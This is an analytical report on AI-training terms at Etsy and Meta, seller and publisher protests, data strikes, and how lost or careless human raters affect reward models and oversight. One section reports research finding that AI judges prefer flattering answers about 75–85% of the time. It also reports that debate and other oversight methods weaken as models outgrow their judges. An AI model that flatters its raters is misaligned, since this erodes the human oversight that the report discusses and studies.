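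The November statement of purpose is somewhat better for sellers because it ties AI development to Etsy's services, whereas the October version listed improving those services as one possible use among others. However, the core licence still lets Etsy authorize other companies to use the content, and it is unclear whether the narrower wording about AI would limit that right.

Sellers ended up with slightly less ability to opt out than before, because the revised terms only refer them to the privacy policy for choices about personal information. Etsy gave up something it said it had never intended to do and kept the permission it wanted.

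### Closed shops and the Christmas season

There appears to be no count of the sellers who left. The evidence consists of individual cases, though the headlines of Lang's *Artists Leave Etsy In Droves Over New AI Training Terms* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Many Etsy sellers close up shop over site's new AI policy* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, suggest large numbers. Aaron Millard, a Canadian greeting card artist, deleted a shop with 11,200 sales and more than 3,000 reviews after eight years. Cognitive Surplus, another seller that left, had made 67,000 sales. The creators of the webcomic War and Peas, who live in Germany, also closed their shop.

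According to *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out* (Sataua, 2026), Etsy had 5.8 million active sellers in the third quarter, 6.5% more than a year earlier. That is a net gain of about 30,000 a month. If 10,000 sellers had closed their shops in protest, Etsy would have lost less than 0.2% of its sellers and replaced them in about ten days at that rate. The next quarterly figure is therefore unlikely to show how large the protest was. Each shop also counts equally in that figure, whether it has made 67,000 sales or opened last week.

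A researcher with a list of shops from before 26 October could check which ones had closed by January and compare the closure rate with that of the same weeks a year earlier. Sellers of original illustrations have more to fear from image generators than sellers of beads or fabric, so comparing their closure rates would help separate the effect of the terms from ordinary closures. Weighting each shop by its past sales would show whether Etsy had lost mainly established sellers.

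Withholding content is harder on Etsy than on an art site. A DeviantArt artist can keep an account and post new pictures on Instagram, but an Etsy seller who stops adding listings earns less. Etsy also announced on 22 October that most physical products must have at least one unedited photograph of the actual item. The rule is meant to prevent misleading AI images, but it also requires sellers who stay to keep supplying genuine photographs.

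Closing a shop costs the most just before Christmas. Suppose a hypothetical shop earns $500 a month, except in November and December, when it earns $2,000 a month. If the owner needs three months to build up the same sales elsewhere, closing at the start of November costs $4,500 in lost income, compared with $1,500 at the start of January. The owner also permanently loses the reviews that helped buyers trust the shop.

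A seller who waits until January to leave has by then traded under the new terms for two weeks. An earlier version of Etsy's *Our House Rules* counted even browsing the site as agreement and told people who disagreed not to use it. The War and Peas creators called the timing "insidious" because it limited sellers' freedom to decide. Leaving earlier may not protect old work, because the existing licence survives the closure of a shop. If that licence already permitted AI training, the sellers who left in November gave up their Christmas sales without withdrawing any work from it.

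Millard is not returning despite the revision. More than a year after DeviantArt reversed its default, artists there were still posting less, so Etsy's promise may not bring back many of the sellers who left. The promise may have prevented more closures, but that effect would be difficult to measure.

### Meta's terms for business users' websites

Meta's planned terms applied to business accounts, which companies, artists and publishers use to advertise, sell products or manage a page. As Cole explains in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (2026), the terms would have let Meta take "any content" from domains, web pages or URLs connected with an account, as well as posts on its own services, and use it to develop and train its products. A newspaper could have given Meta access to its website by keeping a Facebook page.

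The journalism site Nieman Lab drew attention to the clause in October. Meta had planned to introduce the terms on 30 October, but moved the date to 20 November after publishers and other users objected. It then removed the word "train" from the list of uses and limited them to "advertising and business products". The limit was probably more important than the removal of "train", since a company can hardly "develop" or "improve" an AI product without training it. Business products could still include AI, because the same changes included terms for Meta's generative advertising tools.

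The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, feared that Meta's new terms could let the company gather publishers' material for AI. Meta told Nieman Lab that the edits did not broaden its existing rights and that websites could use robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages to avoid. It said it had postponed the terms to allow time to explain them. If Meta is right about its existing rights, the postponement gave publishers little new protection, because the old terms remain in force.

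People in the UK and EU could separately object to Meta's use of their personal information for AI, and some explained how on Instagram. Cole, in the US, did not see this option. Objecting would not necessarily have helped a business, since European data protection rules cover information about people rather than companies.

### The Norwegian injunction and the pause

On 27 October, the Norwegian newspaper group Amedia said that it and nine other media companies had asked an Oslo court to block Meta's terms. The applicants included the broadcasters NRK and TV 2 and the publisher Schibsted, according to EconoTimes' *Norwegian Media Groups Seek Court Order Pausing Meta Terms* (2026). The court ruled in their favour the next day, according to *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), from their trade body MBL, and Skipperø's *Oslo tingrett sa nei til Meta* (2026).

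The order temporarily stopped Meta from applying the changes until a final decision on whether they were lawful. EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026) reports MBL's argument that the terms could affect any Norwegian business with a Facebook or Instagram page. On the day of the ruling, Meta's vice president of communications, Andy Stone, promised to consult industry groups before changing the policy, even if this took until after 20 November.

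The European Commission received a formal competition complaint on 22 October. In the UK, a minister told the House of Lords that the Competition and Markets Authority was in direct contact with Meta. Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*, later reported that the authority had said it would conduct its own investigation.

In early November, Meta announced that the changes "will not take effect on November 20, 2026". It promised a further update but gave no new date. The pause was not limited to Norway, although a Norwegian court would not normally decide what Meta does in other countries. Meta had also delayed and reworded the terms before the court ruled. The injunction was therefore probably one of several reasons for the pause, along with complaints elsewhere and press coverage.

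### Data strikes and bargaining power

In *Data Strikes* (2019), the computer scientists Vincent, Hecht and Sen studied whether users can put pressure on technology companies by withholding data. They simulated protests using ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They distinguished a data strike, in which people delete their data but keep using the service, from a boycott, in which they also stop using it. In each simulation they removed some users' ratings, retrained the system and counted how many of the recommended films users liked, as a share of what a perfect system would achieve.

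In a simulation using data from about 6,000 users, the recommender system scored 77.4% when it had everyone's data. A boycott by 30% of users reduced the score to 53.9%, but a data strike by 30% reduced it only to 76.7%. Nearly all the damage from the boycott came from losing users rather than from worse recommendations. Losing 30% of users would reduce the score to 54.2% (0.7 × 77.4%) even if the rest got recommendations as good as before.

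The drop from the strike was small, but it removed about half the benefit of personalization, because showing everyone the same recommendations would have caused a drop of only 1.4 percentage points. Part of this loss fell on the strikers, who no longer got personal recommendations. For everyone else, the benefit of personalization fell by 25%. In a larger dataset with about 138,000 users, it fell by only 4%, probably because the remaining ratings still contained most of the same patterns.

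*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a general limit on small strikes. The more data a company has, the less each additional piece improves its models, so a company with billions of users may hardly notice a small strike. Contributors have the most power when they can withhold data without losing much themselves and the company cannot easily replace that data.

By that standard, Etsy's sellers were in a weak position. Leaving was expensive, and listings from millions of other shops remained available for training. They also had less control over their old data than the simulated strikers, who could delete it. Sellers of unusual work may be harder to replace. In the film simulation, when half of the horror fans went on strike, accuracy fell about seven times as much for the remaining horror fans as for other users, although both losses were tiny. One Etsy seller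 who asked on Reddit for an opt-out described work based on months of research into tribal designs, little of which had appeared online. If such sellers left, a model would have few other examples to learn from.

Etsy revised its terms anyway, which suggests that data was not the sellers' main source of power. They also supply the goods that buyers come for. Goyal told them that the company's success was "tied to yours", and a month earlier Etsy had promoted human creativity as one of its main attractions in the age of AI. Buyers may care about the issue too. In a survey cited by Okeke, 39% of Americans believed that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. A seller who gives up Christmas income is also a more convincing protester than one who complains and stays. The high cost of leaving kept many sellers on the site, but it probably made the departures that did happen more newsworthy.

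Sellers can also give their data to a competitor, which Vincent and Hecht (2021) propose as an alternative to withholding it in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*. *Data Leverage* reports that data from about 20% of a system's users could give a competitor roughly 80% of the best possible performance. A group too small to harm Etsy's models could therefore still improve a rival marketplace's search or recommendations. But the rival would also need enough buyers, and sellers who move lose their Etsy reviews.

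The Norwegian publishers had a cheaper way to protest. They could ask a court to stop the terms while keeping their Facebook and Instagram pages, and they could split the cost. If a court case cost $200,000 and the new terms would cost each of ten publishers $100,000 (again, invented numbers), none would sue alone. Together, they would each pay $20,000 to avoid a much larger loss. The same case would be worthwhile for 10,000 Etsy sellers who each stood to lose $500, since each would pay $20. But someone would have to find and organize those sellers, whereas the Norwegian publishers already had a trade body. About 180 media companies supported their case.

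An earlier version of Etsy's *Our House Rules* required users in North and South America to settle most disputes through individual arbitration and to give up class actions. If that rule still applies, a Canadian seller such as Millard cannot easily join other sellers in suing Etsy, and closing the shop is one of the few ways left to put pressure on the company.

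## What lost or biased feedback does to reward models and oversight

In the simulated data strike, film recommendations became only slightly worse when 30% of users withheld their ratings. A reward model can also do without many of its labels if the remaining ones are careful and come from the same mix of people. Careless labels do more harm, although a developer can partly make up for them by collecting more. Losing one kind of rater is the most serious problem, because those who stay may prefer different answers, and collecting more of their labels will not correct the result. For many tasks, AI judges and automatic checks have reduced the number of human ratings developers need, so it matters more who provides the remaining ones.

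### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which underlies both reward models and Arena's ranking, gives each answer a positive strength, u. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

A reward model's score, r, is the natural logarithm of u, which turns this into the formula given earlier. Running the formula backwards gives the score difference that best fits a set of votes. If a share p of raters prefer A, then

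r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a difference of 0, and an 80% majority gives ln 4, or about 1.39.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that this assumes every answer has a true value. It also assumes that each rater adds a personal bias to that value and picks the answer with the higher total, and that the differences between these biases are independent random draws from a single distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement is only noise around a common value, and it averages out as more people vote. But if experts as a group lean towards one answer and casual users towards another, the fitted score depends on the mix of people who voted.

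Sun and colleagues point out that Arena had compared each of 130 models more than 26,000 times on average, whereas a reward model is usually trained on only one comparison of each answer. The reward model has to estimate an answer's score from comparisons of similar answers, so the percentages in the examples below refer to many similar comparisons rather than repeated votes on one pair.

A single score also hides what people disagreed about. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a safe but unhelpful response, for which the reward model has to trade safety against helpfulness.

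### Careless raters

Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of the labels become random and split evenly between the two answers, the observed share for A falls to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. The score difference shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. Purely random labels move every share towards 50% but not past it.

They do make the preference harder to detect. A's lead over an even split falls from 30 percentage points to 24. Because the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, the developer needs (30/24)², or about 1.6, times as many. For an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 32 labels instead of 20.

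Reward models can still learn when many of their training labels are random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench after some of its training labels were replaced with random ones. The model scored 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half random and 53.2% with all random, which is close to guessing. Its judgments about safety held up well, perhaps because the better answer is often obvious.

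*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how wrong labels affected the trained language model. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. A random label is wrong only about half the time, so if half the labels are random, roughly 25% are wrong, which is still in the range where added errors have the smaller effect.

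Some public datasets may be much worse than that. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program called Cleanlab to flag labels that looked wrong:

| Dataset | Who judged | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Trained annotators | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | 39.0% |
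| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit voters | 47.8% |

The 48% figure for Reddit is almost certainly too high as an estimate of errors. If 48% of the votes were wrong, a model could learn almost nothing from them, yet the Qwen team's Reddit-trained reward model scored far above chance on RewardBench. Cleanlab compares labels with a model's predictions, so it can also flag a sincere vote that reflects an unusual taste or a joke the model missed. The ranking is more believable than the percentages, because HelpSteer's annotators had to pass a training course and Reddit's voters did not.

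Developers cannot easily identify careless raters and remove them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently people rated similar material and found that inconsistency varied continuously, with no separate group of bad raters. Checking by hand also takes a lot of work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) estimates that an expert would have to inspect a few hundred comparisons to reliably judge the work of an annotator who labels 1,000 a week.

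The effort annotators put into their labels strongly affects how much those labels improve a reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same annotators label similar sets of comparisons in three ways. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. It reached 3.2 points when they also followed a strict procedure that required them to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. The sets themselves could differ by up to 0.6 points, so only the last gain clearly stands out. An annotator who resents new terms and skips the search engine might still pick the better answer most of the time, but the labels would improve the reward model much less.

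Careless errors can also be systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a person's judgments may change with working conditions. If a contractor halves the time for every task, as one of GlobalLogic's raters described, annotators may all start to favour answers that look right at a glance. They would then share the same bias, and more labels collected under the same conditions would repeat it.

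### When one kind of rater leaves

Suppose 40 of 100 raters are experts who prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, while the other 60 prefer A only 30% of the time. The pooled share for A is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%, so A narrowly wins. If half the experts leave, the remaining 20 make up 25% of the 80 raters left. Although nobody has changed their mind, the share for A falls to 45%, and the reward model now scores B higher.

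With 100 labels, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a cautious developer would treat the result as uncertain. With 10,000 labels, it is about 1 point, so the developer would be confident that a majority prefers B, even though the original group had no such majority.

Training the language model can enlarge this shift, even with the β penalty. If A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives each equally often, the best policy's odds of giving A are the raters' odds of preferring A, raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, odds of 54 to 46 become about 5 to 1, so the trained model gives A 83% of the time. A model trained on ratings collected after the experts leave gives A only 12% of the time. In the earlier example of careless raters, the trained model would give A almost every time whether the raters' share for A was 80% or 74%.

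A quarter of the experts would have to leave to produce a tie, so smaller departures would not reverse the preference. If losses as large as those on Unsplash and DeviantArt (roughly 10% to 20%) fell entirely on the experts in this example, A would keep between 51% and 53%. Moderate losses would therefore mainly reverse judgments that were already close.

A developer who knows which raters are experts can restore the 54% by counting each remaining expert twice, provided the experts who stayed judge like those who left. Platform votes rarely come with that information. For paid annotation, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone makes this correction.

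Software can sometimes estimate which raters are reliable. *REALM* (2026) tested this on text classification, including comments that crowd workers had labeled as toxic or not. A classifier trained on the majority vote of those workers reached 66.6% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for one trained on the raw labels, because unreliable workers dominated many of the votes. A method that estimated each worker's expertise beat the alternatives by up to 7.7 points on datasets where rater quality varied widely, but gained nothing where trained raters were all about equally good. Whether a comment is toxic is probably easier to settle than which of two essays is better, so the method may help less with preferences.

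In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of raters changes a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven models on one group's ratings at a time. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity of the models' answers by 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points.

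Those effects come from replacing one group completely. If half the women left a balanced group, women's share would fall from 50% to 33%, and toxicity would change by only about 0.6 points if the effect is proportional. Demographic groups differ less than the experts and casual users in the invented example, so selective exit by one demographic group would matter less.

How the researchers combined the ratings made a bigger difference. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained model, averaging them by 22.9 and majority voting by 15.8. Using only unanimous ratings reduced it by just 3.9 points. Raters disagreed in 85% of cases, so the unanimous set was small, which may explain much of its poor result. But averaging and majority voting both produce one label per answer, so the gap between them suggests that minority opinions contain useful information.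 Discarding disagreements to reduce noise could therefore harm a model more than the noise itself would.

Experts can disagree as strongly as anyone. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used shared instructions to rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and least about ADHD.

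Interviews showed that each of the three psychiatrists had a coherent approach, but one put the most weight on safety, another on keeping the person engaged, and the third on cultural background. Some pairs of raters differed consistently by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. If the psychiatrist who put safety first stopped taking part, the average rating would move towards those of the other two, and hiring more people who shared the remaining psychiatrists' approaches would not move it back. Three people are too few to show how common each approach is. Jafari and colleagues also cite simulations in which even low levels of random noise badly degraded reward models, which is less reassuring than the results of the experiments above.

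### Training with fewer human ratings

Training needs no ratings when a program can check a model's output and use the result as the reward, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the solution to a maths problem. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that this works only for tasks with a clear correct answer, which rules out much of what people ask chat assistants for.

For other tasks, developers can use an AI model as the judge. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the first chat assistant trained this way learned from AI labels about harmlessness and human labels about helpfulness. More recent methods often use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks separately. A rubric for medical advice might ask whether the answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which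 combining checkable tasks with rubric scores did better than using either alone.

Once an expert has written a rubric, a model can apply it to any number of answers. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used a small, fixed amount of expert time this way to train an agent that searches financial documents. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the models wrote their own rubrics, which worked about as well as physicians' rubrics for two of the three models tested.

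These methods reduce the number of people a developer needs, but increase each person's influence. If one psychiatrist's rubric is used to score a million answers, that psychiatrist's approach affects every score. The three psychiatrists in the mental health study would probably have written quite different rubrics.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often judge better than non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality annotations can still improve them. If so, a developer could lose much more when a few specialists leave a platform than when thousands of casual voters do.

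Experiments by Liu and colleagues support preferring quality over volume. Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs did not improve on their initial reward model. Filtering a sample of such pairs with AI models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples gained 0.9 points over AI filtering without them. The researchers used human labels in a first stage covering about a million pairs, then had models select and relabel the rest without further human help, for a final set of 26 million. The AI judges dated from 2025 or earlier, and current ones might do better without human examples.

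Developers can also learn more from each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among raters as a sign of how strongly people preferred an answer. It matched the benchmark score of a standard Bradley–Terry reward model with about 30% fewer pairs. That reduction would more than offset a 20% loss of comparisons if the raters who left were typical. But the method needs several people to judge the same pair, and it cannot recover the opinions of a group that has left.

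### How researchers check AI judges

An AI judge can be biased, and it repeats its bias in every label. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), AI judges preferred the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. People's ratings can also reward flattery, as they may have with GPT-4o, but replacing annotators with judges like these would have made that problem worse.

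AI judges are also weak at predicting people's taste in creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models on pairs of creative texts for which people's preferences were known. On average, the models picked the preferred text 53.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Reward models trained on preference data averaged 58.2%, and the best of them reached 81.8% in English. These tests are more than a year old, and AI judges have improved since.

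The newest AI judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas produced by AI. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. For a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation was only 0.43. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other on one of six qualities, the soundness of an idea, which was also the quality the experts agreed on least.

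*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with experts who judged pairs of research reports. The model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The model could get this result without being a better judge than the experts, by learning the usual expert opinion, including any mistake most experts make. Suppose each expert independently chooses the more popular report 70% of the time. Two experts then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a judge that always chooses the more popular report agrees with each expert 70% of the time, close to the model's 68%. The sample was also small, with 50 human judgments of 10 pairs, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

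In medicine, many researchers rely on AI judges with little checking. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) examined 49 studies that used them. No human experts checked the judge in 13 of the studies, and only one to four did in another 21. Only five studies used 20 or more experts. A larger review of 134 studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found that AI judges often came fairly close to experts' judgments, but agreement varied greatly with the task and the rubric. It recommends using AI judges alongside experts.

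Such checks need far fewer labels than training a reward model from scratch, but the labels must be made carefully. If the three experts who check a judge are rushed or share one point of view, the developer may approve a judge that repeats their errors millions of times.

### Judging systems that know more than their judges

Human oversight becomes harder when an AI system's answers go beyond the knowledge of the person checking them. One proposal is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject.

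Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer whether or not it was true, did not help. With several judges and a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

These AI judges were right far more often than people, both before and after the debate, although the study's title suggests that people judge better. Even after a debate, individual people were wrong more than four times in ten. But half the people started with false beliefs and the AI judges did not, so the scores are not directly comparable. The study is better evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes than that people should replace AI judges.

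Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their decisions. On panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a mistaken minority corrected itself. On diverse panels, the pattern reversed. If human panels behave the same way, losing some kinds of judges more than others could weaken oversight even when enough judges remain, because those who stay would be more alike.

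*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger than its judge.

People therefore still do several jobs that checkable rewards and AI judges do not fully cover. They decide what counts as a good answer when there is no correct one, judge matters of taste, test whether AI judges are reliable, and look for harmful behaviour that no existing rubric mentions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites the hiring of human specialists by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as a sign that specialists' labels remain valuable even to companies with the strongest models.

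### From photographs and posts to ratings

The studies of Unsplash, DeviantArt and Lofter measured how much work people posted for an audience. Ratings differ from that work in ways that could make people either less or more worried about reuse. An artist may fear that a model will copy a style that took years to develop, but a person who clicks on the better of two answers reveals very little, so most raters have less to lose from reuse than artists do. A specialist who writes a detailed rubric reveals more, and might reasonably worry about training a competitor.

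Paid annotators need the income, so they are less likely than volunteers to quit over terms they dislike, and developers can often replace those who do. But an archive helps developers less when they lose ratings than when they lose posts, because each new model needs fresh judgments.

The findings about who leaves differ between the three platforms, but they may still carry over better than the size of the overall drop. None of these studies could detect people who stayed but put in less effort, which is a harder problem for ratings than people leaving.

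The dataset that Wang and colleagues built shows how losing a few raters could matter in a language with little data. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries judged 40,476 pairs of answers, with three to five people on each pair, or roughly 19 to 32 judgments per person. If a fifth of them had quit at random, the others could have made up the loss with five to eight more judgments each. But only about 180 of the pairs were in Polish. At the average rate, fewer than 30 people would have been enough to judge them all, so the project could have lost most of its Polish raters with almost no change in its total number of raters.

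## Legal limits, consent and payment as ways to keep contributors

A platform that wants to keep its contributors has to convince them that it won't change the terms again. A promise alone gives them little assurance, since breaking it can be profitable. Laws, consent rules, payments and open licences help only as far as they make the promise hard to break. US privacy law does this mainly when a company made a clear promise in the first place. European law gives people a right to object that a platform's terms can't take away, but it usually lets the company use their data until they object. A narrow licence binds a platform more firmly than a privacy policy. Payment can keep people on a platform, but in two recent economic models it can also leave them with fewer customers or less income.

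### Broken privacy promises in US law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Its first case about a changed privacy policy concerned Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme. The company had promised not to sell or rent customers' details without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting names, addresses and phone numbers to marketers, along with the age ranges and gender of customers' children. In June it rewrote the policy to allow this. The FTC (2004) alleged that the company took no other steps to alert customers and went on renting out data collected under the old policy.

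Under the settlement with the FTC, Gateway could share the old data only if people opted in, and it could not apply later changes retroactively without their consent. It also gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar case against 1Health, a genetic testing firm. The firm had expanded the list of companies that could receive customers' data to include supermarket chains and supplement makers. 1Health agreed to pay $75,000 and to get consent before sharing health data, including data collected before the change.

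These sums would not deter a large platform. Violating a final FTC order costs far more, up to $50,120 per violation in 2023. The law therefore makes breaking a promise expensive mainly for companies already under such an order.

In February 2024, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI in a blog post, which did not create a new rule. They warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The warning leaves a large gap because it covers only companies that go back on their privacy commitments. Reddit's user agreement already allowed the company to license public comments, so it could sell them without changing a promise. A company that claims broad rights from the start is in a safer legal position than one that promises restraint and later changes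 its terms, so companies have a reason to promise less.

Enforcement can also come very late. In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which it accused of sharing nearly three million users' photos with the outside company Clarifai in breach of OkCupid's privacy policy. Clarifai, which was developing image recognition systems, had received the photos in 2014. PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026) reports that the settlement included no fine and did not directly address the photos already shared. Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them.

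The FTC has since narrowed its approach to AI. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a July 2025 government plan requiring the agency to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate customer reviews. The agency still pursues companies that deceive consumers, and in July 2026 it proposed a policy under which AI companies could not rely on disclosures buried in their terms of service.

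That makes enforcement against retroactive changes uncertain. In Gateway's case, the FTC treated the company's false promises as deceptive but its retroactive use of old data as unfair. Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) notes that Republican commissioners tend to use unfairness charges more sparingly, and that only two of the commission's five seats were filled. However, the 2004 vote was unanimous, so the principle has had wide support.

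Even a final order may not last its full term. In 2022 Twitter settled charges that it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for account security. In June 2026 the FTC asked for public comments on a petition from X, Twitter's successor, to cancel the resulting order or end it that year. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reports that the order would then end sixteen years early, and that X called the change critical to American leadership in AI. Villafranco (2026), in *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, used the petition to question the agency's general default of 20-year orders.

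### Applying new terms to old contributions

Under ordinary contract law, one side cannot change an agreement alone. Platforms therefore reserve the right to amend their terms and treat continued use as acceptance. US courts often accept such changes if users had clear notice. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a federal appeals court refused to bind a customer to terms that a telephone company had only posted on its website, because customers don't have to keep checking for changes.

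A Texas judge went further in *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009). Blockbuster's terms required customers to settle disputes through arbitration, but the company could change the terms at any time, and nothing stopped it from applying a change to earlier events. The judge called its promise to arbitrate illusory and refused to enforce the clause. Neither case concerned a licence to use people's work, so a court might treat AI training differently.

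A 1993 EU directive lists contract terms that may be unfair to consumers, including terms that let a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. It protects consumers rather than traders, so it may not help someone who sells on Etsy.

The original licence matters more than any of these rules. A platform with a perpetual licence for almost any purpose may not need to amend its terms before it trains a model. If contributors have licensed their work only for display and promotion, the platform needs their agreement for other uses, such as training, unless a copyright exception applies. The same limit binds anyone who buys the platform, so a narrow licence is the closest a company's own terms can come to an irrevocable promise.

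### The European right to object

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits new uses of personal data whatever a platform's terms say. A company must state its purposes when it collects data, and it may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose without consent or a specific law that allows it. To judge compatibility, the company must consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the likely consequences of the new use, and any safeguards.

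The company also needs a legal basis for the use. AI developers often rely on "legitimate interests", a basis that doesn't require consent. The company must have a legitimate aim and need the data for it, and people's interests must not outweigh that aim. People can object on grounds relating to their situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests could justify some AI training. One factor is whether people could reasonably have expected their data to be used this way. That should make training on a ten-year-old post harder to justify than training on one written after a clear announcement.

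Legal challenges in Europe to AI training on users' posts have had mixed results. In August 2024 X agreed to stop using some European users' posts to train its chatbot, Grok, after the Irish regulator took it to court. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, giving weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. That ruling was preliminary, and the Norwegian injunction against Meta in 2026 was also temporary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training, with people having an unconditional right to object.

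A platform cannot remove the right to object by changing its terms, because the right comes from law. However, it does not help people who never learn about the training, and removing someone's data from a finished model is difficult. The right also covers only personal information, such as a vote linked to a user's account.

### What consent costs developers

A platform that wants to go beyond the legal minimum can apply new terms only to future contributions, so that people know what they are agreeing to each time they post. This leaves less data for pretraining. The invented platform from the start of this report, with a million archived posts and 9,000 new ones a month, would need more than nine years to collect as many posts under the new terms. Developers who want human feedback lose less, because they need fresh judgments anyway. Anthropic's 2025 terms came close to this design, since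 they left old chats out of training unless the user resumed them.

Requiring contributors to opt in gives them more control, but it can leave developers with fewer contributors and a smaller share of experts. Suppose a site has 40,000 experts and 60,000 casual users, and that 5% of the experts and 20% of the casual users agree to AI training. The developer gets 14,000 people, of whom 14% are experts, compared with 40% on the site. If each person judges five pairs of answers, the group still produces 70,000 comparisons, more than OpenAI used in its summarization project.

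As with raters who leave, the developer can give each remaining expert more weight, but this cannot help where almost nobody is left. If 300 of the experts know about a rare disease, about 15 will have opted in, and one unusual view could strongly influence the result.

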